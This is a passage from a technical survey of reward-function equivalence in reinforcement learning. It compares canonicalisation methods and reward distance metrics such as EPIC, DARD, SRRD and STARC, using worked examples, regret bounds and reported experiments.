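The expected reward is 0.75 times the lobby's number plus 0.25 times the loading bay's, so each training step changes the lobby's number three times as much. If both numbers start at 0, they end at 2.4 for the lobby and 0.8 for the loading bay. If the lobby's number starts at 0 and the loading bay's at 2, they end at 1.8 and 2.6. Both models fit the data perfectly, since 0.75 × 2.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 2 and 0.75 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 2.6 = 2.

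An attribution would show a preference for the lobby in the first model and for the loading bay in the second. The data support neither preference. Both are accidents of training that come entirely from the starting values.

Regularisation, which usually penalises large weights, makes the result more consistent but not more meaningful. Of the pairs of numbers that fit the data, 2.4 and 0.8 have the smallest sum of squares. A small penalty on the squares would therefore push both models towards a preference for the lobby, only because the robot goes there more often.

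Neural networks complicate this because they use the same weights for different inputs. Training on one transition can change the reward the network assigns to another. That change may be a sensible generalisation, but it depends on the network's design, initialisation and regularisation as well as the data.

An attribution need not ignore everything the data leave undetermined. If the robot always ends up in the loading bay after deployment, the number for the loading bay affects its decisions, even if that number was an accident. Someone checking the reward for use in new environments would want to see that number.

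### New environments and wrong assumptions

Skalse and colleagues prove that S'-redistribution can give the expected reward in deployment any value, for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between training and deployment, without changing any expected reward in training. This holds for any true reward and any two sets of transition probabilities.

Skalse and Abate extend this to the discount factor. If a data source can't reveal potential shaping, it cannot guarantee the right optimal policies under even a slightly different discount factor, except in environments where actions have no effect on the next state. To see why, suppose that training uses γ₁ and deployment uses γ₂. We can split the shaping term into two parts:

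γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s')

The part in square brackets is potential shaping for the new discount factor, so it is harmless. The remainder is an extra reward for reaching s', and its size is limited only by the potential.

In the version of the robot example where setting out always leads to the lobby, let the potential be 1,000 in the lobby and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 2 + 900 = 902 for reaching the lobby and 10 − 1,000 = −990 for the delivery. Setting out returns 902 − 0.9 × 990 = 11, as before. If γ is then changed to 0.91, setting out returns 902 − 0.91 × 990 = 1.1 under the same shaped reward, compared with 11.1 under the original reward. Parking returns 6, so it becomes the better choice under the shaped reward.

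These are worst cases, and a trained model is unlikely to contain such a large potential, especially if regularisation keeps its outputs small. The theorems show that the data don't guarantee that a reward will work in new environments, but they don't show that rewards usually fail there.

All of these results also assume that the learning algorithm has the right model of how the demonstrator behaves. In practice, people do not follow any of the standard models exactly. Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the model are harmless, given unlimited data:

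| Assumption about the demonstrator | When the learned reward still has the right optimal policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | Only if the assumption is correct | Not guaranteed even if the assumption is correct, except in trivial environments |
| Chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the optimal Q-function | If the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
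| Maximises reward plus an entropy bonus | No simple description | If only the temperature is wrong |

A wrong β or temperature only rescales the learned reward, so it doesn't change the ranking. An attribution that ignores rescaling would also give the same result. The table also suggests that an algorithm can identify the optimal policies from many kinds of irrational demonstrators, as long as they choose the best actions most often.

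Errors about the environment are more serious. According to Skalse and Abate, none of the three assumptions can guarantee a nearly correct reward if the algorithm uses a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong transition probabilities. They point out that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that a demonstrator's discount factor is hard to infer from behaviour.

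Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to large errors in the reward. But the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely in practice.

These larger errors change which policies are best, so ignoring differences between equivalent rewards does not remove them, and an attribution should show them. But a reader can't tell from the attribution whether a feature stands out because the demonstrator cared about it or because the algorithm used the wrong discount factor.

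## Putting a reward function into canonical form

An attribution that ignores potential shaping must give the same result for every reward in an equivalence class. One way to guarantee this is to pick one member of the class by a fixed rule and explain that member instead. The chosen member is the reward's canonical form, and canonicalisation is the procedure that finds it.

The rule should give the same output for any two equivalent rewards, so that the attribution doesn't depend on the shaping. The output should also be equivalent to the input, or the attribution will explain a reward with different optimal behaviour. Skalse and colleagues add that the rule should be linear, so that doubling a reward doubles its canonical form. Dividing the canonical form by a measure of its size then removes positive rescaling. The rules below differ in how they remove the additive changes.

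### EPIC: comparing with random jumps

Gleave and colleagues introduced the idea as the first step of EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Their rule needs a distribution over states and another over actions. Draw two states S and S' independently from the first and an action A from the second. The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

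If we shape R with a potential Φ, each of the four terms changes:

| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s', A, S')] | γ²E[Φ(S')] − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s, A, S')] | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S')] |
| −γE[R(S, A, S')] | γE[Φ(S)] − γ²E[Φ(S')] |

In the sum of the right-hand column, the Φ(s), Φ(s') and γ² terms cancel. This leaves γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')], which is zero because S and S' have the same distribution.

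Let m(s) be E[R(s, A, S')], the average reward for jumping from s to a random state. The canonical form is R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) minus a constant. This is potential shaping with m as the potential, so for γ below 1 the result is equivalent to R. It is the only member of the class for which a random jump from any state earns zero on average.

For a neural network, we can estimate the averages from N random pairs of an action u and a destination x. The last term is a constant and doesn't affect a gradient, so each transition needs 2N extra evaluations. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 pairs in most experiments and 4,096 in a quick version.

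The shaping cancels even with a single pair, as long as we use the same pair throughout. The estimate is then R(s, a, s') + γR(s', u, x) − R(s, u, x), and shaping changes it only by the constant (γ² − γ)Φ(x). More samples are still worthwhile because they make the result less sensitive to errors in the reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that an error of λ in the reward for going from x to x' by action u changes the correction by at most

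λ(1 + γp(x))p(u)p(x')

where p is the probability of drawing each state or action. With 100 equally likely states, four equally likely actions and γ = 0.9, this is about 0.0025λ. With a single sample, the same error could pass into the correction at full size.

A drawback of a broad distribution is that most of the transitions it samples are impossible. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 gridworld, which has 10,000 pairs of states but fewer than 400 transitions that an agent moving one square at a time can make. Gleave and colleagues query the impossible transitions on purpose, because they may become possible in a new environment.

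This is reasonable for a reward that someone wrote down, but less so for a learned one. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a home robot never teleports across a room during training, so the reward model's output for teleporting is likely to be arbitrary. Two networks could differ only by shaping on every transition the robot can make and still have different EPIC forms, because they assign different rewards to teleporting. An attribution computed from the EPIC form would also include the network's gradients at these impossible transitions.

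Terminal states need care too, because m may not be zero there. Jenner and colleagues treat a terminal state as looping back to itself forever. The EPIC form usually gives this loop a nonzero reward, and is equivalent to the original reward function only if the agent keeps collecting that reward.

EPIC does not remove S'-redistribution, which suits a reward for use in unknown environments.

### DARD: comparing with nearby moves

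Wulfe and colleagues avoid most impossible transitions by drawing next states from a model of the environment, which may itself be learned. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

Here S' is a state the agent could reach from s with a random action, and S'' is one it could reach from s'. Shaping changes the first three terms by a total of γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γE[Φ(S')], and the last term by the negative of that amount. Wulfe and colleagues recommend the method for physical environments whose dynamics are unlikely to change between training and deployment.

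The last term can still involve impossible transitions, because it pairs a neighbour of s with a neighbour of s'. Suppose a robot in a corridor moves from cell 2 to cell 3. A random move from cell 2 leads to cell 1 or 3, and one from cell 3 leads to cell 2 or 4. Pairing these independently can produce a jump from cell 1 to cell 4. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that such transitions are much closer to realistic ones than EPIC's.

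A more serious objection, from Skalse and colleagues, is that the output may not be equivalent to the input, because the last term depends on s and s' together in a way that no potential can reproduce. Applying the rule twice may also give a different answer from applying it once. They say it is unclear whether the output even ranks policies in the same order as the original reward.

If the reward depends only on the next state, so that R = f(s'), two of the terms in the DARD form cancel, leaving f(s') − E[f(S')]. This is the reward minus the expected reward of a random action from s.

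Now suppose a robot chooses between two charging docks, with γ = 0.9. The first dock gives a reward of 2 on every step, and both of the robot's actions keep it there. The second gives a reward of 1, but one of the two actions sends the robot down a stairwell, where it gets −9 on every step forever. The first dock is the better choice because its return is 20, compared with 10 for going to the second and staying there.

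In the DARD form, staying at the first dock earns 2 − 2 = 0. A random action at the second dock earns (1 − 9)/2 = −4 on average, so staying there earns 1 − (−4) = 5. Including the first step, the returns are now 0.5 for the first dock and 44.5 for the second. The second dock's return is higher because a random action there can send the robot down the stairwell, which lowers the average subtracted from the reward for staying.

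DARD compares two rewards, and for that purpose it may be enough that equivalent rewards have the same output. It is a poor choice for explaining a single reward, because the explanation could describe a reward with different optimal behaviour from the original.

### SRRD: working from incomplete records

Sometimes a reward is known only for a set of recorded transitions. The averages in EPIC and DARD are then missing terms, so the shaping no longer cancels. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrated this with eight states and a reward of 1 for every transition, plus random shaping. They computed EPIC's canonical reward for one transition in 1,000 simulations. When every transition was recorded, the result was always the same. With about a third missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with about 77% missing it was 7.36.

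Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses six sets of states. S₁ contains states that follow s', and S₂ contains states that follow s. S₃ contains all the starting states on record, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

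The first four terms follow the pattern of EPIC, but the sets of states may have different distributions. Shaping therefore leaves a remainder:

E[γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)]

The other four terms are rewards for leaving S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄, and each cancels one part of the remainder. They also bring in the potentials of S₅ and S₆, but these cancel because each appears twice with opposite signs.

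Six of the eight terms use transitions that follow the environment's dynamics, so the records are likely to cover them. The last two terms pair states that may be far apart, but some of those pairs should still be on record because S₃ includes the states in S₂, and S₄ includes those in S₁. The cancellation is exact only if no required reward is missing.

SRRD avoids the fault in the dock example because each correction depends only on s or only on s'. In a task that never ends, the corrections add up to potential shaping if S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution. If they don't, the output may still be outside the original reward's equivalence class.

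SRRD also takes more computation than EPIC. With 1,000 transitions and 1,000 samples for the averages, it needs on the order of a billion operations, while EPIC needs about a million. The extra computation makes most sense for recorded rewards. A neural reward model outputs a number for any transition, so there are no gaps to fill, although some of the numbers may be unreliable.

### STARC: the advantage function

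Skalse and colleagues use value functions instead of averages of single rewards. Their STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison) metrics allow several canonical forms, and the simplest is Value-Adjusted Levelling:

C(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S')]

π can be any policy, as long as it is the same for every reward function. S' is the next state after taking action a in state s. By the Bellman equation, E[R(s, a, S') + γVπ(S')] is Qπ(s, a), so the canonical form is Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), the advantage function of π.

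Shaping never changes the advantage, and S'-redistribution doesn't either, because it leaves Q-functions as they are. So the rule removes both kinds of change, and its output is always equivalent to the input in the environment where we compute it.

In the delivery-robot example, delivering the parcel has an advantage of 0, because the robot has no other option in the lobby. The parcel's value is instead reflected in the advantages at the depot, which are +2.5 and −2.5 under the coin-tossing policy.

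Averaging over next states also makes the canonical form independent of s', so a saliency map over the next state would be zero everywhere, even for a reward model that depends only on s'. Skalse and colleagues also test a version without the average, R(s, a, s') − Vπ(s) + γVπ(s'). It removes shaping but not S'-redistribution, and it keeps the next state as an input.

To apply the rule to a large environment, we can fix a policy, such as one that acts at random, and train a second network to predict its value function. This only requires sampling from the environment and uses no impossible transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating a value function can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct methods of comparing rewards are supposed to avoid.

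Errors in the estimated value function do limited harm in the version without the average. Even a bad estimate is a valid potential if it is bounded and zero at terminal states, so the result is still equivalent to the original reward. But two equivalent rewards may produce different results because their value networks make different errors. The attribution would then still explain a reward equivalent to the original, but it would no longer be fully independent of the shaping.

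### The smallest equivalent reward

The last rule chooses the member of the class with the smallest values overall. Give each allowed transition a positive weight w, and choose the potential Φ that minimises the weighted sum of squares

Σ w(s, a, s') [R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)]²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with one unknown for each state. Setting the derivative with respect to Φ(s) to zero shows that the solution, R*, must satisfy

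Σ wR* over transitions out of s = γ Σ wR* over transitions into s

Jenner and colleagues define the divergence of a reward at a state s as the left side minus the right side, divided by a weight for that state. The name comes from physics, where divergence measures how much more of something flows out of a point than into it. The smallest reward in the class has zero divergence everywhere.

The geometry is like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line. If we treat a reward as a long list of numbers, one for each transition, then all possible shaping terms form a flat subspace. Jenner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, every reward splits in exactly one way into a shaping term and a divergence-free part at right angles to it. "At right angles" means that

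Σ w(s, a, s') R*(s, a, s') [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] = 0

for every potential Φ. More shaping changes only the first part, so the divergence-free part is the same for every member of the class. By Pythagoras's theorem, adding any nonzero shaping term to it makes the sum of squares larger.

The divergence-free form is in the same equivalence class as the original reward, and it uses only the allowed transitions. The distance between two such forms is never greater than the distance between the original rewards. But the form depends on which transitions are allowed, so opening a new door in a gridworld can change it throughout the grid even though the reward model is the same. EPIC's canonical form does not change as long as its distributions stay fixed.

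Skalse and colleagues extend the idea to S'-redistribution and prove that exactly one reward is still smallest when size is measured by any weighted sum of squares. Under other measures of size, the smallest reward may not be unique.

If there are too many states to list, we could represent Φ with a network and train it to minimise the same sum over sampled transitions. This may be hard to do accurately. When Gleave and colleagues fitted potentials by gradient descent to find the closest match between two rewards, the approximation errors were substantial.

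### One reward, several saliency maps

These rules can give different results even for a very simple reward. In the earlier three-state example, f is 1, 0 and −1 for states A, B and C, and γ is 0.5. The agent can stay in its current state or move to any other. The original reward is f(s'), and the shaped reward is 2f(s).

Start with EPIC and give all states equal probability. For the original reward, a random jump earns 0 on average, so the canonical form is just f(s'). For the shaped reward, a random jump from s earns 2f(s), so the canonical form is

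2f(s) + 0.5 × 2f(s') − 2f(s) = f(s')

The two rewards have the same canonical form, as they should.

To find the smallest reward, we consider rewards of the form pf(s') + qf(s). Two of these are equivalent if they have the same p + γq, because the agent collects pf for entering a state and qf, discounted by γ, for leaving it one step later. Both of our rewards have p + γq = 1.

Now give all nine transitions equal weight. The rewards for leaving a state s add up to 3qf(s), since the values of f at the three destinations add up to 0. Similarly, the rewards for entering s add up to 3pf(s). Zero divergence therefore requires q = γp. Combining this with p + γq = 1 gives

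(f(s') + γf(s)) / (1 + γ²) = 0.8f(s') + 0.4f(s)

The sum of squares over the nine transitions is 4.8, compared with 6 for f(s') and 24 for 2f(s).

The table shows the gradients when we again describe each state by one input x, with f(x) = x. For the advantage, we treat the action's destination as a separate input.

| Rule | Canonical form | Next state | Current state | Action's destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
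| EPIC | f(s') | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest reward, equal weights | 0.8f(s') + 0.4f(s) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Smallest reward, staying put counts four times as much | f(s') | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of a random policy | f(destination) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage of a policy that always stays put | 2f(destination) − 2f(s) | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Every row ignores shaping, and every canonical form has the same optimal policies, but the current state has a gradient of 0, 0.4 or −2, depending on the rule. The negative sign in the last row means only that an agent in a good state has more to lose by leaving. Someone who saw only that row might conclude that the model penalises the agent for being there.

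The canonical form depends on the weights and the policy as well as the rule. If transitions where the agent stays put get four times the weight, the smallest reward becomes f(s'), the same as EPIC's.

Canonicalisation therefore makes a saliency map reproducible, since two people who start with equivalent rewards and use the same rule and settings will get the same map. The choice of rule is still a convention. Jenner and colleagues compare it to gauge fixing in physics, where researchers choose one of many equivalent descriptions of a system to make calculations definite. A saliency map of a canonical reward should come with the name of the rule and the distributions, weights or policy it uses, because a feature that stands out under only one rule may be a product of that rule.

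### Curl: a quantity that needs no representative

Some quantities are the same for every member of the class, so there is no need to choose one. Jenner and colleagues define the curl of a reward on pairs of two-step paths that start in the same state and end in the same state. Suppose one path goes from s₀ through x to s₂, and the other goes through y. The curl is the difference between their returns:

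[R(s₀, a, x) + γR(x, b, s₂)] − [R(s₀, a', y) + γR(y, b', s₂)]

Shaping adds γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀) to both returns, so their difference stays the same. Positive rescaling multiplies the curl by λ without changing its sign.

In the three-state example, the curl is f(x) − f(y) for the original reward, the shaped reward and the smallest reward. The curl includes both the step into a state and the step out of it, so the disagreement about whether a state matters on entry or exit disappears. The brightness of the robot's lobby carpet doesn't affect the curl either, because brightness cancels out of the return.

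Jenner and colleagues prove that a reward with zero curl for every pair of paths consists entirely of shaping, provided that any two transitions from the same state can be followed by transitions that meet again one step later. Without this condition, the curl can miss important differences.

For example, if parking and delivering lead the robot to two separate terminal states, the paths never meet and there is no curl to compute. If both lead to a single "finished" state that loops back to itself with a reward of 0, the robot can either park and wait one step or go through the lobby and deliver. The returns are 6 and 11 respectively, so the curl is 5 in favour of delivering, with or without shaping.

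The curl also compares two paths, so it cannot measure how much one transition is worth on its own. In the three-state example, the curl is 1 for going through A rather than B, and 2 for going through A rather than C. Anyone who uses the curl for attribution still has to choose which alternative to compare with.

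## Measuring the distance between reward functions

Canonicalisation removes the shaping from a reward but not its scale. The distance between two rewards is therefore computed by canonicalising both, dividing each by its size and measuring the difference between the results.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the obvious alternative, squared error (the average squared difference between the two rewards' outputs), can be a misleading measure of how differently two rewards rank policies. Multiplying a reward by a large positive constant doesn't change how it ranks policies, but the squared error between the original and the multiple can be arbitrarily large. A tiny reward and its negative rank policies in opposite orders, but the squared error between them is small because both are close to zero.

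### EPIC as a distance

EPIC compares canonical forms by their Pearson correlation, ρ. This is 1 if one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, −1 if it is a negative multiple plus a constant, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. Gleave and colleagues turn it into the Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance between two rewards is the Pearson distance between their canonical forms, over transitions drawn from a chosen coverage distribution. It ranges from 0 to 1, but the distance between unrelated rewards is √0.5, or about 0.71, so a distance of 0.7 indicates almost no correlation.

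In the three-state example, the reward for entering A, B or C is f = (1, 0, −1). With equal weight on all nine transitions, f(s') is already in EPIC's canonical form. A second reward, (0, 1, −1), swaps the values of A and B. Multiplying the two rewards state by state gives 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3. Both rewards have mean 0 and variance 2/3, so their correlation is (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5 and the distance between them is √(0.5/2) = 0.5.

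| Reward compared with f(s') | Best state to go to | Mean squared difference | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10f(s') | A | 54 | 0 |
| 2f(s), the shaped version | A | 3.33 | 0 |
| (0, 1, −1) for entering A, B, C | B | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| −f(s') | C | 2.67 | 1 |

The reward in the table with the smallest squared error from the original sends the agent to the wrong state, while the one with the largest is equivalent to the original.

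EPIC is a pseudometric, so it obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two reward functions is at most the sum of their distances to any third. This helps when the true reward is hard to query. If a proxy that is easier to query is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the proxy plus 0.05.

Gleave and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. The first correlates the returns of whole episodes. Shaping can distort the correlation if episodes start in different states, because a large potential makes the starting state account for most of the variation in returns. The second uses gradient descent to search for the nearest equivalent reward. In PointMass, a task where the agent moves along a line towards the origin, the two methods gave distances of 0.56 and 0.58 between a pair of equivalent rewards,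 while EPIC gave less than 0.001. The search took 31 hours, compared with 17 seconds for a rough version of EPIC.

### The regret bound and its coverage constant

A small distance is reassuring only if it limits how badly things can go. Gleave and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, following the optimal policy for R_B instead of the one for R_A has a regret under R_A of at most

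16K‖R_A‖₂ D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of R_A. The constant K depends on how well the coverage distribution matches what the two optimal policies do. At every time step, K times the coverage probability of a transition must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition. If the coverage probability is 0.01 and one policy is certain to make the transition at some step, K must be at least 100. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that either policy makes, no K is large enough and there is no bound.

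A uniform distribution over all combinations of state, action and next state always works, but K can then be as large as the number of combinations. Leaving out impossible transitions makes K smaller and the bound tighter.

The bound applies in any environment where the condition on K holds, including ones nobody has tested, but it can be very loose. In the three-state example, K is 9 and the root mean square of f is 0.82. Using that as the size of f, the bound for the swapped reward is 16 × 9 × 0.82 × 0.5 / 0.5, or about 118. The actual regret is 2, because the agent goes to B for a return of 0 instead of to A for a return of 2. No two policies in this example differ in return by more than 4, so the bound is informative only for EPIC distances below about 0.017. The bound still guarantees that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does.

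### The STARC recipe

Skalse and colleagues turn the procedure into a general recipe. Choose a canonicalisation c that removes both potential shaping and S'-redistribution, a norm n that measures size, and a metric m. Each reward becomes

s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R))

unless its canonical form is zero everywhere, in which case it stays zero. The STARC distance is m(s(R₁), s(R₂)).

There are many options for n and m, including the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), and the L∞ norm (the largest absolute value). The gap between the best and worst policies' returns can also serve as n. For its theoretical work, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the smallest equivalent reward and the L2 norm, and halves the result so that it lies between 0 and 1.

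EPIC nearly fits this procedure. Two canonical rewards with mean 0, length 1 and correlation ρ are √(2 − 2ρ) apart, and half of this is √((1 − ρ)/2), the Pearson distance, which EPIC uses. But EPIC's canonical form doesn't remove differences due to S'-redistribution, so rewards for transitions that can never happen still affect the distance.

### Soundness, completeness and the objection to EPIC

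Skalse and colleagues ask for a guarantee relative to what is at stake. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under R₁, and suppose that R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that switching from π₁ to π₂ never loses more than

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

It is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that some switch of this kind loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). Soundness guarantees that the loss is small when the distance is small, and completeness guarantees that some switch loses return when the distance is large.

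Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that EPIC is neither. Yet EPIC has a regret bound, which they extend from optimal policies to any pair of policies. EPIC can have this bound without being sound because the bound is relative to the size of the reward, ‖R₁‖₂, while soundness is relative to the range of returns. The size can be much larger than the range, since a reward can be enormous on transitions that no policy ever makes.

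The three-state example shows this. Choosing to go to A always takes the agent to A, so landing in B instead is impossible, but a reward function still assigns that transition a reward. On the possible transitions, let R₁ be f(s') and R₂ be −f(s'). On the impossible ones, let both rewards be M if the agent lands one place after its chosen state in the cycle A, B, C, A, and −M if it lands one place before. With equal weight on all 27 combinations of state, action and next state, the EPIC distance is 1/√(3M² + 1).

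| M | EPIC distance | Root-mean-square size of R₁ | Distance × size | Regret under R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 8.2 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.0058 | 82 | 0.47 | 4 |

Under R₂, the agent goes to C instead of A and loses the full range of returns. The EPIC bound still holds because the size grows as fast as the distance shrinks, but the distance of 0.0058 alone would lead a reader to conclude that the rewards were almost equivalent. A STARC distance ignores impossible transitions, and the halved L2 version gives 1, its maximum.

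Comparing the rewards only on possible transitions would also raise the EPIC distance to 1 here. Gleave and colleagues allow this, but Skalse and colleagues say that using different distributions for canonicalising and comparing breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results.

The same objection applies to DARD. Suppose an agent moves around a cycle of three states whatever actions it takes, and two rewards differ only on impossible transitions. All policies are equally good under both rewards, but Skalse and colleagues show that the DARD distance between the rewards is above zero, so DARD is not complete.

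They also prove that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors, so in that sense there is little left to improve. The constants may still be large, so two STARC distances can disagree about which of two rewards is closer to a third.

### The case for ignoring the dynamics

EPIC is deliberately sensitive to impossible transitions. Gleave and colleagues give the example of two gridworld rewards, Path and Cliff, that have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff takes a longer route to avoid falling. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but someone who only watched trained agents on a dry floor might think they were equivalent.

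Completeness is also impossible for any distance that has to work in every environment. In an environment where actions don't affect what happens next, the regret is zero for every pair of rewards, however different they are.

Skalse and colleagues reply that anyone who plans to use a reward in a new environment can compute the STARC distance with that environment's transition probabilities. This is a good answer if the new environment is known. If it isn't, EPIC at least compares the rewards on transitions that might become possible. Skalse and colleagues also describe STARC-like distances that do this, but with weaker guarantees than STARC.

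### Tests with exact calculations

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 pseudometrics on 49,152 pairs of rewards, using randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. They checked how closely each pseudometric correlated with the regret of optimal policies.

| Canonical form | Normalisation and metric | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | L2 for both | 0.778 |
| DARD | L2 for both | 0.782 |
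| Advantage of a random policy (STARC-VAL) | L2 for both | 0.856 |
| Advantage of a random policy (STARC-VAL) | L1 for both | 0.873 |
| EPIC | Weighted L∞, then plain L∞ | 0.052 |

The advantage did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 cases when both used the same norm and metric. But the last row shows that a poor choice of norm can worsen the results far more than a poor choice of canonical form.

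Eight of the ten best pseudometrics used the advantage. The other two used the version that keeps the next state as an input. This is encouraging for attribution, because attribution on the advantage itself assigns nothing to the next state. However, the version with the next state did well only with norms that weight transitions by their probability.

These conditions suit STARC. The environment was the same for the distance and the regret, and was small enough for exact calculation.

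### Coverage and changed environments

Gleave and colleagues tested a change of environment in PointMaze, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. A second version of the maze has the wall in a different place. They learned four rewards from synthetic data and measured each one's EPIC distance from the true reward in the first maze, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy or a mixture of the two. They then trained agents on each reward in both mazes. AIRL is a method that learns from demonstrations, and Mirage is a reward they designed to make the distances misleading.

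| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, first maze | True return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
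| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The EPIC distances clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, in both mazes and under all three coverage distributions. The search for the nearest equivalent reward was much less stable. It put the states-only AIRL reward 96 times as far away as the preference reward under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage.

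The evidence for finer distinctions is weaker. The preference reward was further from the true reward than the regression reward was, but it led to a better return in the second maze.

Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot and an expert has no reason to go there, so data from either policy gives a tiny distance, even though an agent trained on Mirage does very badly. A mixture of the two policies gets around the wall like the expert and then wanders, so its data covers the spot and gives a larger distance. Gleave and colleagues note that any black-box test, including training an agent and watching it, can miss differences in states it rarely visits.

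### Learned rewards and missing data

EPIC worked in PointMaze even though it queries impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues chose environments where such transitions were more likely to cause trouble. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a scene while avoiding moving balls, and they deliberately gave the learned rewards an input that behaves badly when the agent teleports. In Reacher, the agent controls a robot arm. The table shows distances from the true reward, computed with random-policy coverage. Agents trained on the true reward earned returns of 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher.

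| Environment | Reward | DARD | EPIC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Shaped true reward, noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Shaped true reward, noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
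| Reacher | Preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC places good rewards about as far from the true reward as unrelated ones. When Wulfe and colleagues trained the regression model on shuffled transitions like the ones EPIC uses, its distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014, which confirms that the distance had been large because the model had not been trained on such transitions.

In Reacher, EPIC rates the preference reward as closer to the true reward than the regression reward is, although the preference reward yields less than half the return. DARD ranks the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 are too close to indicate such a large difference in performance. DARD is also less reliable when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze,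 where EPIC did well.

Nyanhongo and colleagues studied reward samples with many transitions missing. They compared samples from a reward and its shaped copy in 20 × 20 versions of a gridworld and Bouncing Balls, so the correct distance was always 0. SRRD came closest to 0 when the samples covered few transitions. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, the samples covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions, and EPIC did almost as badly as comparing the raw rewards.

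They then used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards whose agents were known. The tests covered seven domains, from gridworlds to hospital records, with four types of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. With game scores from StarCraft II as the rewards, accuracy was 76.5% for SRRD, 69.5% for DARD, 67.4% for EPIC and 65.5% for the raw rewards. But recognising an agent is a different task from predicting regret, so these results don't show that SRRD is a better guide to safety.

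### Estimation noise and practical use

STARC distances are harder to estimate when states are continuous. Skalse and colleagues compared hand-written rewards in Reacher using the advantage of a random policy and L2 norms. They did not halve the distances, so they range from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
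| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

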